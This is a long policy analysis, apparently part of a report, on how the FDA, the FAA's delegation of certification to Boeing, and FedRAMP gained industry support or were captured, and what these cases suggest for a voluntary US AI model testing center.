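In autumn 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. About 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the product only because the company called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. Patent-medicine makers and their advertisers had been fighting a stronger law since 1933, but after the deaths Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. A company now had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and could sell it if the FDA did not object within a fixed period. The larger companies mostly came to accept this requirement. They had laboratories that could produce the evidence, which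 many small makers of remedies lacked.

The next law, the 1962 amendments, began as an attempt to lower drug prices. Senator Estes Kefauver wanted to weaken drug patents, and the industry fought him. Meanwhile an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept refusing to clear thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe, because she wanted more evidence of its safety. It turned out to have caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004) reports that observers of the amendments argue the FDA's refusal played a crucial role in the wider discretion that Congress then gave it. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and had to wait for the agency's explicit approval. The law left out Kefauver's patent proposals. The industry's trade association and the drugmaker Upjohn both went to court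 over how the FDA applied the new standard of proof, and lost.

By 1992 the main complaint about the FDA was delay. It took more than 29 months on average to review a new drug, and 70% of new medicines were approved abroad first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). Companies had opposed earlier proposals to charge them for reviews, partly because Congress might have cut the agency's budget by the same amount. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 addressed this fear by having the fees supplement what Congress provided, and in return the FDA agreed to meet performance goals and maintain its staffing, according to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026). In the first five years, $329 million in fees paid for 696 more employees, and the average review fell from 30 months to 15, according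 to FindLaw.

The fees gave companies a direct interest in how many people the FDA employed, though they gave the agency no new authority over companies. They also protect the agency's ordinary budget, because the FDA may collect them only if the government's own spending on drug review stays above a set minimum. Suppose an agency gets $100 million from Congress and $200 million in fees, and loses the fees if Congress provides less than $95 million. A $10 million cut by Congress would then cost the agency $210 million, and every company with a pending application would have reason to object.

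### Why a strict regulator makes a good drug worth more

A patient usually can't tell whether a drug works, even after taking it. Some people recover without treatment and others get worse despite a good one. Suppose that half of all new drugs work, that a course of a working drug is worth $100 to a patient, and that the rest are worthless. If a regulator approves every working drug and a share *r* of the worthless ones, an informed buyer will pay up to

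100 × 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*r*) = 100 / (1 + *r*)

for a drug on the market. Suppose also that a working drug costs $60 a course to develop and make, and that a review adds $10.

| Regulator | What buyers will pay | Profit on a working drug |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | −$10 |
| Approves half of worthless drugs | $67 | −$3 |
| Approves one worthless drug in ten | $91 | $21 |

Without a regulator, buyers don't trust the drugs on sale, so a company whose drug works loses money and leaves the market to rivals whose worthless drugs cost almost nothing to make. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the example of bad used cars. A strict review makes the working drug profitable and shuts out most of these rivals, but a lax one does neither, because buyers still don't trust the drugs and the good company also has to pay for the review.

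*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009) presents a formal model of how approval affects consumers' confidence in the products on sale. In a set of slides, Carpenter (2009) wrote that such regulation "also makes a market". This gives honest companies a reason to want a strict regulator, though each would still prefer leniency for its own drug. The drug industry as a whole can therefore defend the FDA while individual companies lobby for exceptions.

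A company also needs approval simply because the law forbids it to sell its drug without the FDA's permission. It therefore needs somebody at the agency to read its application, whether or not buyers trust the result. A company that needs the FDA only for this reason would be just as happy if Congress abolished the requirement.

### Reputation with several audiences

*Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2010) argues that the FDA's reputation was the main source of its power and also one of the ultimate limits on that power. The agency had to impress several audiences, including scientists, doctors, legislators, the companies it regulated and the general public. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (*Peering into gearworks of FDA*, 2010) that the public supported the agency because people believed it had kept them safe and generally got things right. A company unhappy with a decision could complain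 to Congress, but a senator who took its side would be attacking the agency that had kept thalidomide off the US market.

Companies also began to follow the agency's wishes before it ordered anything. The FDA could refuse an application after years of expensive work, so it made sense to ask in advance what evidence it would accept. Over time the agency shaped how people thought about testing drugs. In *How The FDA Remade Drug Development*, a former FDA official who writes as learninghealthadam found this "conceptual power" the most striking idea in Carpenter's book. For example, the division of clinical trials into three phases comes from the FDA's 1963 rules.

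A reputation for vigilance can also make an agency too cautious. The victims of a dangerous drug that the FDA approved are much easier to identify than the people who died while a good drug was under review. *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, Reason's critical review of the book, describes regulators in its subtitle as having "entrenched and extended their own power". *Drug Kingpin*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, admires the history but finds it less useful for understanding what motivates regulators.

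The effects of reputation and law are hard to separate because the FDA's standing and its legal powers grew together, in 1938 and again in 1962. Kelsey's judgment about thalidomide mattered because the 1938 Act let her hold up the drug. Reputation probably helped the agency get more power than the sponsors of those laws first proposed, and keep it afterwards, but a good reputation probably would not have achieved much without a veto to begin with.

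### How a neutral regulator favors established companies

Economists have often treated an advantage for big companies as evidence of capture. Carpenter's 2004 paper shows that the same advantage can appear when the regulator is neutral. His model resembles the one that he and David Lewis used for agency closures. The regulator watches a drug's effects in trials and decides when to stop waiting and approve it. The harm it has observed by time *t* is

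*X*(*t*) = *μt* + *σz*(*t*),

where *μ* is the drug's true danger, *z*(*t*) is random noise and *σ* is the amount of noise. Approval, like closing an agency, is hard to reverse, so the regulator waits longer when it has more left to learn. Its remaining uncertainty about the drug's danger is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1/(*s* + *v*) + *t*/*σ*²),

where *s* measures how much drugs vary in general and *v* how unsure the regulator is about the company. Each application tells the regulator more about the company, so *v* is lower for one that has applied many times.

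Suppose *s* is 1, *σ*² is 4 and *t* is in years. For a very familiar company, *v* is close to 0, so *S* starts at about 1. For a newcomer with a *v* of 3, *S* starts at 4 and takes three years of data to fall to 1. If the two companies' drugs look equally safe at the start, the regulator will tend to approve the familiar company's drug sooner. This can hold even if that company's safety record is slightly worse than average, because the regulator has a better idea of what to expect from it.

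When organised patients are demanding a treatment, approving the first drug for their disease relieves much of the pressure on the regulator, so a second drug may wait longer for approval even if it is better. Large companies often have the money to be first, and a delay that could bankrupt a startup does them little harm.

Carpenter cites evidence that large companies do better. Research found that the 1962 amendments reduced innovation more among small companies than large ones, and that between 1990 and 1992 companies with more employees and more applications got faster approvals. To distinguish his explanation from capture, he proposes testing whether the advantage of size shrinks once researchers account for how many applications a company has made before. The model's main weakness is that its companies do not change what they submit in response to the regulator, whereas real companies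 do.

Loyal industry support does not prove that a regulator has become lenient, or that it is honest. In the model, an established company can do well under strict and honest reviews, which gives it a reason to defend them. But Carpenter also points out that these advantages can make capture more rewarding for large firms.

### Reform without abolition, 1994 to 1997

In 1994 Newt Gingrich, soon to become Speaker of the House, told a biotechnology conference that the FDA was "the leading job killer in America" and that he was designing a replacement. BioWorld (1994) reported that nobody in the largely sympathetic audience challenged him. The Spokesman-Review's *Medical Firms Fund Fda Critics* reported that Burroughs Wellcome, Searle and Johnson & Johnson had given money to the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a group close to Gingrich that was planning a study on privatizing many of the FDA's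 functions. The companies may have wanted a good relationship with Gingrich more than his plan. The Cato Institute went further, proposing that Congress let companies opt out of the FDA's efficacy testing, eliminate user fees and phase out the agency's safety reviews.

The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade association for brand-name drugs, did not take up these ideas. With help from three former FDA commissioners, it prepared its own bill to improve the approval process, according to The Pharma Letter's *US PhRMA FDA reform bill planned for May*. Alan Magazine, the head of the medical device makers' association, often criticized the agency, but the Los Angeles Times opinion piece *Even Drug Companies Fear Its Abolition* quotes him as saying, "We are for a strong FDA. They are our credibility." The piece adds that approval helps protect companies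 from lawsuits.

Patients also made radical changes difficult. When a 1996 bill would have changed the standard of proof for effectiveness, people with life-threatening illnesses objected that they did not want to be "guinea pigs for unproven drugs". BioWorld (1996), which reported their objection, also reported that Republicans softened their tone that year, possibly because attacking the FDA looked risky before an election.

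The user fees were due to expire in 1997, and Henry Miller, a critic of the FDA, wanted Congress to use the deadline to force through much larger reforms. In *Congress' Pusillanimity Prevents Real FDA Reform*, he complained that Congress had settled for a half-baked compromise. According to LLRX, Senator Edward Kennedy held up the bill for months until its sponsors modified or dropped provisions he opposed.

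PhRMA and the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO) considered the final law a triumph, according to Pharmaceutical Representative's *Update from Washington*. The industry left the approval system in place and agreed to pay an estimated $600 million in fees over five years in return for promises of faster development and review. Companies also won the right to send out journal articles about unapproved uses of their drugs, as long as they later applied for approval of those uses. Consumer groups thought the deal left the public worse off. Public Citizen's *Consumers Blast White House Signing Ceremony for Anti-FDA Bill* objected to many of the changes, including less frequent reporting of injuries from medical devices.

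In these years, several think tanks proposed ways for drug companies to avoid needing FDA approval, but the industry's largest association asked for faster reviews instead. This is some evidence that the companies valued the approval itself. But the association may also have feared a public backlash, or wanted to protect what its members had already spent on meeting the existing rules.

### The mifepristone letter of 2023

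In April 2023 a federal judge in Texas, Matthew Kacsmaryk, suspended the FDA's 23-year-old approval of mifepristone, a drug used in abortions. Drug executives quickly published a letter demanding that the decision be reversed. The letter had dozens of signers at first, including Pfizer's chief executive (CNN, 2023), and soon had more than 500 (BenefitsPRO, *500 pharma and biotech CEOs call for reversal of abortion pill ban*, 2023).

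Most of these companies had no stake in mifepristone but were worried about their own drugs. The signers warned in their letter that if courts could overturn approvals without regard for the science, "any medicine is at risk for the same outcome as mifepristone", as quoted in PharmTech's *Pharma leaders rebuke federal judge's ruling on FDA authority*. They also described a reliable FDA as essential to high-risk investment, according to Medical Xpress' *Pharma CEOs say US abortion pill ruling threatens drug development* (2023). A company may spend a decade developing a drug before earning anything from it, and an approval is worth less to investors if a judge can cancel it 23 years later.

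Signing the letter carried little political risk with the administration, since the Justice Department was appealing the ruling. The White House publicised the letter in a release preserved by The American Presidency Project's *ICYMI*. Even so, executives of Moderna, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson had not signed when Drug Topics' *Hundreds of pharma executives sign open letter condemning mifepristone ruling* was published. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it did not rule on the executives' argument.

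### The staff cuts of 2025

The next threat to the FDA came in February 2025, when the Trump administration began firing staff at the public health agencies. PhRMA and BIO avoided criticizing the administration. According to BioCentury's *Prioritizing relationship with Trump and Kennedy, BIO and PhRMA do not protest* (2025), their leaders feared retribution that could deprive them of White House support on other matters, including changes to the program through which Medicare negotiates drug prices. AdvaMed, the device makers' association that Magazine had led under an earlier name, did object.

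At the end of March the administration forced out Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official. BIO warned that the loss would "erode scientific standards", in a statement quoted in KFF Health News' *Biotech Industry Wary After Top FDA Vaccine Official Forced To Resign*. On 1 April the health department dismissed 3,500 FDA employees. It said it had spared reviewers and inspectors, but the cuts reached staff who wrote guidance, as well as project managers who kept companies informed about their applications, according to Skadden's *Mass Layoffs at FDA Could Have the Greatest Impact on Products* (2025).

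Biotech executives and investors protested much more directly than PhRMA had. In No Patient Left Behind's *A Letter to Senate HELP Committee Chairman Bill Cassidy*, they described a company whose dispute with the FDA had stalled because its contact there wasn't sure any senior staff would be left to review it. Another company had begun working with European regulators earlier than planned. The letter asked the government to protect the user fees and lift a hiring freeze on critical jobs. Some of its signers also named eight employees they wanted rehired, most of whom worked on planning or the fee program.

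Carpenter suggested in 2004 that high staff turnover at a regulator might hurt large companies less, because their outside reputations make up for the knowledge the regulator loses. A small biotech with one drug, little cash and no track record needs an experienced reviewer much more than Pfizer does. Carpenter's suggestion fits the pattern of protest in 2025, although the big companies also had more to lose on drug prices.

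The protests may have had some effect. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., admitted that about 20% of the people dismissed would need to return, according to BioPharma Dive. FDA (2026) minutes show that at least three of the eight people named in the letter were representing the agency in fee negotiations by May 2026. But errors in the layoffs, or the agency's need to keep collecting fees, could explain those outcomes just as well. Fierce Pharma's *In letter to Makary, biotech CEOs push for FDA stability* reported that biotech leaders were still complaining about inexperienced reviewers in November 2025.

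### The next five years of fees

The current fee program expires on 30 September 2027. Congress treats each renewal as a bill it must pass, so every five years companies get a chance to bargain over how the agency works. Patient and consumer groups attend separate consultation meetings. According to FDA (2026), at one of these meetings in April 2026 the agency gave consumer groups an overview of an agreement it had been negotiating with the industry, and the groups raised concerns about public health outcomes and transparency.

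In February 2026 the industry's negotiators learned that the FDA had used fee money for part of the severance pay of employees laid off the year before. They objected that the fees were for reviewing drugs, and said they had supported a plan to hold money in reserve on the assurance that the money would go toward hiring. The FDA replied that it had a legal duty to pay severance, and that the layoffs made it possible to lower the companies' fees. The industry answered that it "had not asked for these RIFs", meaning the layoffs, according to FDA (2026) minutes.

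The negotiators then accepted an agreement that was, for the first time in thirty years, "shorter, cheaper, and lighter on hiring" (Hobbs, *Watchdog Wednesday*, 2026). They also seem to have replaced a proposed $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad with a $2 million discount for those that run them in the United States (BioCentury, *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy*, 2026). The agreement is due to reach Congress by 15 January 2027. BIO supports it, and the Chamber of Commerce wants Congress to renew the fees well before the deadline.

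So the companies defended the program and the rule that fees should pay for reviews, but they did not insist on replacing everyone the FDA had lost. The consultant Steven Grossman says in BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind* that a fee pays for timely reviews and more FDA reviewers but does not guarantee a favorable decision.

### What carries over to AI testing

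The most obvious difference from the FDA is that the US center has no approval power, and OpenAI, for one, wants to keep it that way. A drug company short of money will still pay the FDA's fee, because it has nothing to sell without approval. A developer charged a similar fee for a voluntary test could decline the test. The clause that ties fees to a minimum level of government spending would help any testing body, but it only works if companies have to keep paying.

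AI also lacks an equivalent of the effectiveness standard. The FDA approves a drug for a particular use, after trials that usually compare patients who take it with patients who don't. A frontier model has thousands of uses. The center tests mainly for dangerous abilities, so a hospital can learn very little from a good result about whether the model reads scans accurately.

The harms also fall on different people. A bad drug usually injures the person who takes it, so buyers value approval and, in the example of the two kinds of drugs, pay for strict testing. Much of the benefit of AI testing goes to people who aren't buying the model. If a model helps a stranger attack a power grid, a company that bought the model to write its invoices may lose nothing. The company would pay little extra for proof that the model had passed a test for such abilities, unless a court, an insurer or a government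 customer gave it a reason to care.

Test results for AI models would also lose their value faster than those for drugs. The FDA's median approval time is now 12 months for an ordinary application and 8 for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and a successful drug may sell for decades. A frontier model may have a successor within months. A testing body's knowledge of a developer would stay useful for longer. Carpenter's model suggests that this knowledge would favor the few developers that submit models regularly, even if the testers were perfectly fair. It also suggests that the 2026 departures harmed the center, since experienced staff take that knowledge with them.

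The FDA's history supports a stronger objection, that industry began defending the agency only after disasters and legal power had made it unavoidable. The 1906 law was 31 years old when Massengill sold its elixir, and the industry had spent the previous four years fighting a replacement. Companies did not begin paying for reviews until 1992. In its early decades the agency depended on its statute, doctors, women's organisations and reformers in Congress. The US center has no statute and is only three years old. Drug companies' later loyalty is therefore little evidence of how a weak testing body can survive its first ten years.

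The American Medical Association, a private organisation, is a partial counterexample. From 1905 it reviewed drugs that companies submitted voluntarily, and its journal accepted advertisements only for drugs that had passed. The association had no legal power over the companies, but it controlled access to doctors, which they wanted. A voluntary AI test could gain defenders in the same way if passing it opened a market or lowered costs.

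A disaster might give the center legal power, as disasters did for the FDA, but it would be less likely to improve the center's reputation. Kelsey became a hero in 1962 because American families had largely escaped a harm they could see in Europe. If the center found an equally serious danger in a model, it could only warn the developer and other officials. If the developer released the model anyway, the harm would happen in the United States too, and the center would have to explain why its warning had made no difference.

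## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing: the risk of depending on regulated firms

Aircraft makers need their regulator about as much as drug companies do. An American manufacturer can't sell an airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and each finished airplane needs its own certificate. Boeing therefore had little reason to want the FAA closed. It wanted fast approvals, and Congress and the agency let Boeing's own employees do a growing share of the certification work. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) attributed the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing to "regulatory capture".

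### How Boeing employees came to do the FAA's work

Like aviation authorities in other countries, the FAA delegates some of its work, and it has done so for more than fifty years. It has too few engineers to check everything in a modern airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the product best. Under the older system, the FAA itself appointed individual engineers to examine and test designs on its behalf. Some worked for manufacturers and others were independent consultants, but each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. A former Boeing engineer told The Seattle Times that under this system "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't make the decisions the FAA would have made.

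In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, a program under which it authorizes a company to appoint and manage the employees who act as the agency's representatives. When Boeing joined, the FAA set up a special office to review the company's internal reports and audit its inspections, according to AVweb's *FAA Grants Boeing More Autonomy On Certification*. By 2019 this office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee about 1,500 representatives at Boeing. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists had to answer.

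Congress wanted more delegation so that American manufacturers could keep up with foreign competitors. A 2012 law required the FAA to consider expanding it, over the objections of some of the agency's staff, according to Claims Journal (2019). The law also required the agency to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA set up a committee co-chaired by one of its managers and a Boeing employee who worked on delegation. The agency then used the committee's recommendations to expand the program and to plan a reorganisation meant partly to make approvals faster and more predictable.

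The FAA Reauthorization Act of October 2018 went further, directing the agency to streamline certification and reduce delays, in part by making full use of its power to delegate. It also created an office to make delegation decisions more consistent, and a panel of manufacturers, safety experts and FAA unions to recommend improvements. Boeing spent $15 million on federal lobbying across all issues that year and hired outside lobbyists to press for more delegation, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019). But the provisions were part of a much larger bill that passed easily, so Congress might have expanded delegation without Boeing's lobbying.

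### What investigators found about the 737 MAX

The FAA certified the 737 MAX 19 months before the 2018 law, so the law cannot explain the approval. The investigators were concerned with delegation before the law.

The MAX had new flight-control software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which air meets the wing. In both crashes, a faulty reading triggered the software repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

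In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the plane, it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own review, but later delegated those too.

The House investigators found that Boeing's representatives repeatedly kept important information from the FAA. In 2013 one of them approved a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because colleagues feared that a new function would mean more certification work and pilot training. Several representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator, with a result he considered "catastrophic". They did not tell the FAA, and no rule specifically required them to. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020)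 lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors that the investigators identified.

The FAA also failed to use information it had. When Boeing redesigned MCAS in 2016 to give it more authority over the airplane, Boeing did not tell the FAA office that oversaw its representatives. FAA test pilots in another office knew about the redesign but did not pass the news on. An international review commissioned by the FAA found that fragmented communication made it harder for the agency to recognise the danger. Better-informed specialists would probably have seen that MCAS could overpower the other flight controls.

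The House report concludes that excessive delegation eroded the FAA's oversight, and that a fuller review might have prevented the crashes. It also blames Boeing's design, its assumptions about pilots and its production schedule. Democratic staff wrote the report, which is a reason for some caution, but the international review criticised the same delegation. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and if it had, the rules were inadequate.

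FAA managers were more directly involved in an earlier case. According to Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who testified to the committee, a colleague had proposed enclosing the lithium batteries of Boeing's 787 in a steel container. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided that the batteries did not need one. After two batteries failed in January 2013, producing fire and smoke, the FAA grounded the airplanes and eventually required the container.

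### The 2020 law and the return of delegation

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. The act makes it illegal to put undue pressure on the employees who represent the FAA, or to give them work that conflicts with that role. It makes the agency responsible again for approving these employees individually, and it requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. It also repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had encouraged delegation.

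The act set a deadline of December 2022 for meeting a newer standard for cockpit alerts. Boeing soon lobbied for more time, although other manufacturers had met the deadline, according to The American Prospect's *Boeing’s Lobbying Blitz*. Congress agreed on the condition that Boeing add other safety features to the MAX.

In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 airplanes a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*. Peter DeFazio, who had led the House investigation, said the government still had not solved its Boeing problem, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA’s ‘cozy’ relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*. American Machinist reported that in September 2025 the FAA fined Boeing about $3.1 million for violations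 in the months around the accident.

The FAA continued to delegate work to Boeing after the accident. It had already taken away Boeing's authority to issue certificates for individual airplanes, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years, and that September it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with the agency, according to the FAA. The FAA restored Boeing's full authority to issue them on 20 July 2026. FAA (2026) explains that over eight months, the agency's findings about production quality were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes Boeing's work to regain the regulator's trust as crucial to its plans to increase production.

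Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test delegation because it compared the two arrangements at the same factories over the same period. But Boeing knew the FAA was watching, and may be less careful in a few years. The test also concerned finished airplanes, so it provides little evidence about whether Boeing's employees would report a dangerous feature in a new design, which was the problem with MCAS.

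### What counts as proof of capture

George Stigler gave the classic account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain regulation themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. As in Olson's theory, a small industry can organise more easily than the voters who bear the cost. It can offer politicians votes and money in return for subsidies, higher prices or barriers to new competitors. His evidence included state weight limits on trucks, which protected railroads from competition.

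Stigler's theory explains why an industry might want a regulator, but it makes capture too easy to allege. Almost any rule helps somebody in the industry, and a neutral drug regulator can favor large companies because it knows them better. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused it.

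| What the accuser must show | Boeing and the FAA | The US center in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the public interest requires | Independent review of systems that can crash an airplane | Honest tests whose results reach people who can act on them |
| Policy moved toward the industry's interest | The FAA delegated its review of MCAS to Boeing | The public reports stopped, which may suit some developers |
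| The industry caused the move | Boeing sought more delegation, but Congress and a staff shortage also encouraged it | No public evidence, since White House officials ordered the halt |

The case against Boeing is fairly strong on the first two points and weaker on the third. Much of the pressure for delegation also came through Congress, so the FAA was partly obeying the law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broader definition of capture by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers special interests' influence on any form of state intervention and would include the lobbying of Congress. The table does not support a charge of capture for the US center. Politicians took away the center's public voice, and they may have shared some of the industry's worries about slow releases.

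Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture from weak capture. Capture is strong when the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. It is weak when the industry reduces the regulation's benefit to the public but doesn't eliminate it. The FAA looks like a case of weak capture at worst. Between 2010 and 2018, when delegation was growing, American airlines had one passenger fatality. Opponents of any public body can use evidence of weak capture to argue for closing it when it only needs reform, so the distinction matters to its defenders.

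### Four ways to influence a testing body

A firm can influence its regulator by affecting the regulator's budget. Boeing could affect the FAA's money and powers through Congress, which had to reauthorize the agency every few years. AI developers do not pay the US center, but OpenAI has lobbied for more funding for it, and a body with few supporters may hesitate to annoy one. There is no public evidence that a developer has made its support conditional on a favorable result.

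Staff can also move between a regulator and the companies it oversees. Daniel Elwell left a senior job at the FAA in 2008, worked for an aerospace lobby group and then an airline one, and returned in 2017 as the agency's second-ranking official, according to POGO's *How the FAA Ceded Aviation Safety Oversight to Boeing*. He was running the FAA when both crashes happened. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on AI regulation, points out that the people qualified to work in an industry are often those qualified to regulate it. The US center has employed former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic for this reason. Testers who hope to join a developer may be a bigger risk than those who have left one, but nobody has shown that either group has gone easy on a company. The center no longer publishes its results, and it has so few staff that a statistical comparison would be difficult even if it did.

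The MAX case is most relevant to a third kind of influence, reliance on companies for information. AI testers have an advantage over an official reading Boeing's paperwork because they can examine a model directly. But the developer chooses which version to provide, when to provide it and how much to reveal about its training. Like FAA officials with MCAS, testers may not know what to ask about. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that policymakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, although those companies have their own interests. In interviews with 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), nine mentioned companies' management of information as a means of capture, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting. These are informed opinions about AI policy in general and do not show how often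 developers have misled testing bodies.

Developers can also threaten to stop cooperating with the US center or the UK institute, since testing before release is voluntary. Boeing could not make that threat, because it could not sell airliners without the FAA's approval.

An invented example shows how this can affect even an honest tester. Suppose that continued access to one developer's models would prevent $250 million of harm over the next five years. The tester has just found a serious weakness. A frank public report would prevent $30 million more harm than a vague one, but would raise the chance that the developer withdraws by *p*. The tester does more good with the vague report if

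250*p* > 30,

which is true once *p* exceeds 12%. The developer doesn't have to say anything, as long as the tester believes that it might leave. The same problem comes up with every new model, and if the tester is vague each time, continued access will prevent much less than $250 million of harm. A law that guaranteed access would reduce *p* to zero. So would a market in which the developer could not sell its model without a test.

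There is no public record of a developer making such a threat to either body. That proves little, because both sides would have reasons to keep a threat quiet. Comparing the testers' private findings with what they published would give better evidence, but outsiders can't see the private findings.

### Remedies and their weaknesses

In *Tripartism* (1991), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed giving a public-interest group a formal place in regulation. The group would see everything the regulator sees, join its negotiations with companies, and have the same right to sue them. Other groups could compete for the place, which would discourage the current one from becoming too friendly with the industry. An AI safety organisation with these rights could object if a tester toned down a report. But developers would worry about their secrets, some results would be classified, and few groups have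 the staff to check a technical evaluation. A group that opposed every release could also destroy the cooperation that a voluntary body depends on. The US center has no power to sue developers, so it could not share that power with a group.

Compulsory fees would protect the budget. Congress could charge each of five large developers $2 million a year, whether or not it submitted a model. This would double the center's budget from $10 million to $20 million without replacing any public money. A developer that disliked a result would still have to pay. However, it could refuse to provide its next model, and the industry could bargain for changes whenever the fee came up for renewal, as drug companies do. Creating the fee would also require a law, which the center's supporters have not managed to get in three years.

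A legal duty to publish would make it harder for officials to hide a finding, whether to please a developer or the White House. Congress might require a summary of every test within 90 days, with an exception for details that would help an attacker. Officials could abuse the exception or write summaries too bland to be useful, and developers might share less. The FAA also could not have published the result of Boeing's simulator test, because it never learned of it, so requiring companies to disclose dangerous results is at least as important.

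*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, partly because companies might capture it. *Both eyes open* suggests that a company would find it harder to collude with many private regulators than with one, especially if a public authority also watched them. But the paper says that researchers still need formal tests for collusion. Developers who can choose their own regulator also have an incentive to choose a lenient one.

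A mix of defenders with opposed interests might help more, because each would notice different failures. Aviation had some of this mix. In February 2017, a month before the MAX was approved, three unions representing FAA engineers, inspectors and other staff warned the agency about its planned reorganisation. They wrote that the change would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60%, and that a company under financial pressure would not always judge its own designs correctly. The FAA went ahead with the reorganisation that July. The unions had expertise, organisation and a stake through their members' jobs, but much less influence than the manufacturers.

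For an AI testing body, the opposing interests would have to include groups that lose money when a test is too lenient. A hospital liable for a faulty model, or an insurer that covers the hospital, might want a strict test even if the developer wants a quick one. These groups might defend the body's existence together, but they would disagree about what it should test and who should pay. Relying on them would still be better than depending on developers alone, provided that the customers and insurers had enough at stake to stay involved.

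## FedRAMP: how government purchasing created demand for assessment

The US government buys a great deal of technology and uses it to handle sensitive records. The General Services Administration runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which organises security assessments of cloud services (computing that agencies rent over the internet) before agencies use them. A company can sell its cloud service to private customers without FedRAMP's approval, but it generally needs approval to serve federal agencies, and hundreds of companies have paid for an assessment as a result. Their interest has kept the certificate in demand, but it has not protected the staff who check the products.

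### Who pays, who assesses and who relies on the result

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted a cloud service separately. The program lets agencies share that work. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) describes the traditional route to an authorization.

1. The company finds an agency that wants its service and will act as its sponsor.
2. The company writes a security plan, then hires and pays an accredited private firm to test the service against federal requirements. This assessor writes a report, and the company plans how to fix the problems in it.
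3. The sponsoring agency reviews the documents, decides whether it can accept the risk, and issues an "authority to operate".
4. The FedRAMP office reviews the assessor's work and lists the service as authorized.
5. Other agencies use the same documents when they issue their own authorities to operate, and an assessor tests the service again periodically.

Eight companies gave GAO cost estimates that ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and totaled about $12.4 million. One company's figure of $367,000 covered only its assessor. Sponsoring agencies mostly estimated their own costs at $69,000 to $400,000. The estimates are hard to compare because some companies left out their own labor and others included the cost of rebuilding their systems.

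By April 2023 FedRAMP had authorized 300 services, and the 24 largest agencies had used those authorizations 1,478 times, or about five times per service. A company that spends $1.5 million on one assessment can therefore use it to sell to several agencies. According to ProPublica, the Pentagon requires its contractors to use cloud products that meet FedRAMP standards, so a weapons manufacturer may care about the certificate too.

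### Eleven years from memorandum to statute

Like the US center, FedRAMP began without a statute. The White House budget office created it with a memorandum in December 2011. Unlike the center, it came with an order that its customers, federal agencies, use only approved cloud services. The budget office did not enforce this order well. In the first quarter of fiscal 2023, nine agencies reported that they were still using unauthorized services.

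The best-documented advocates of a statute are members of Congress. Gerry Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, wrote the FedRAMP Authorization Act, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. The House passed a version in early 2020. The Congressional Record's *FedRAMP Authorization Act* shows that Carolyn Maloney brought another version to the floor in 2022 under a fast procedure meant for bills with broad support. Congress then put the measure in the annual defense bill, which became law on 23 December 2022.

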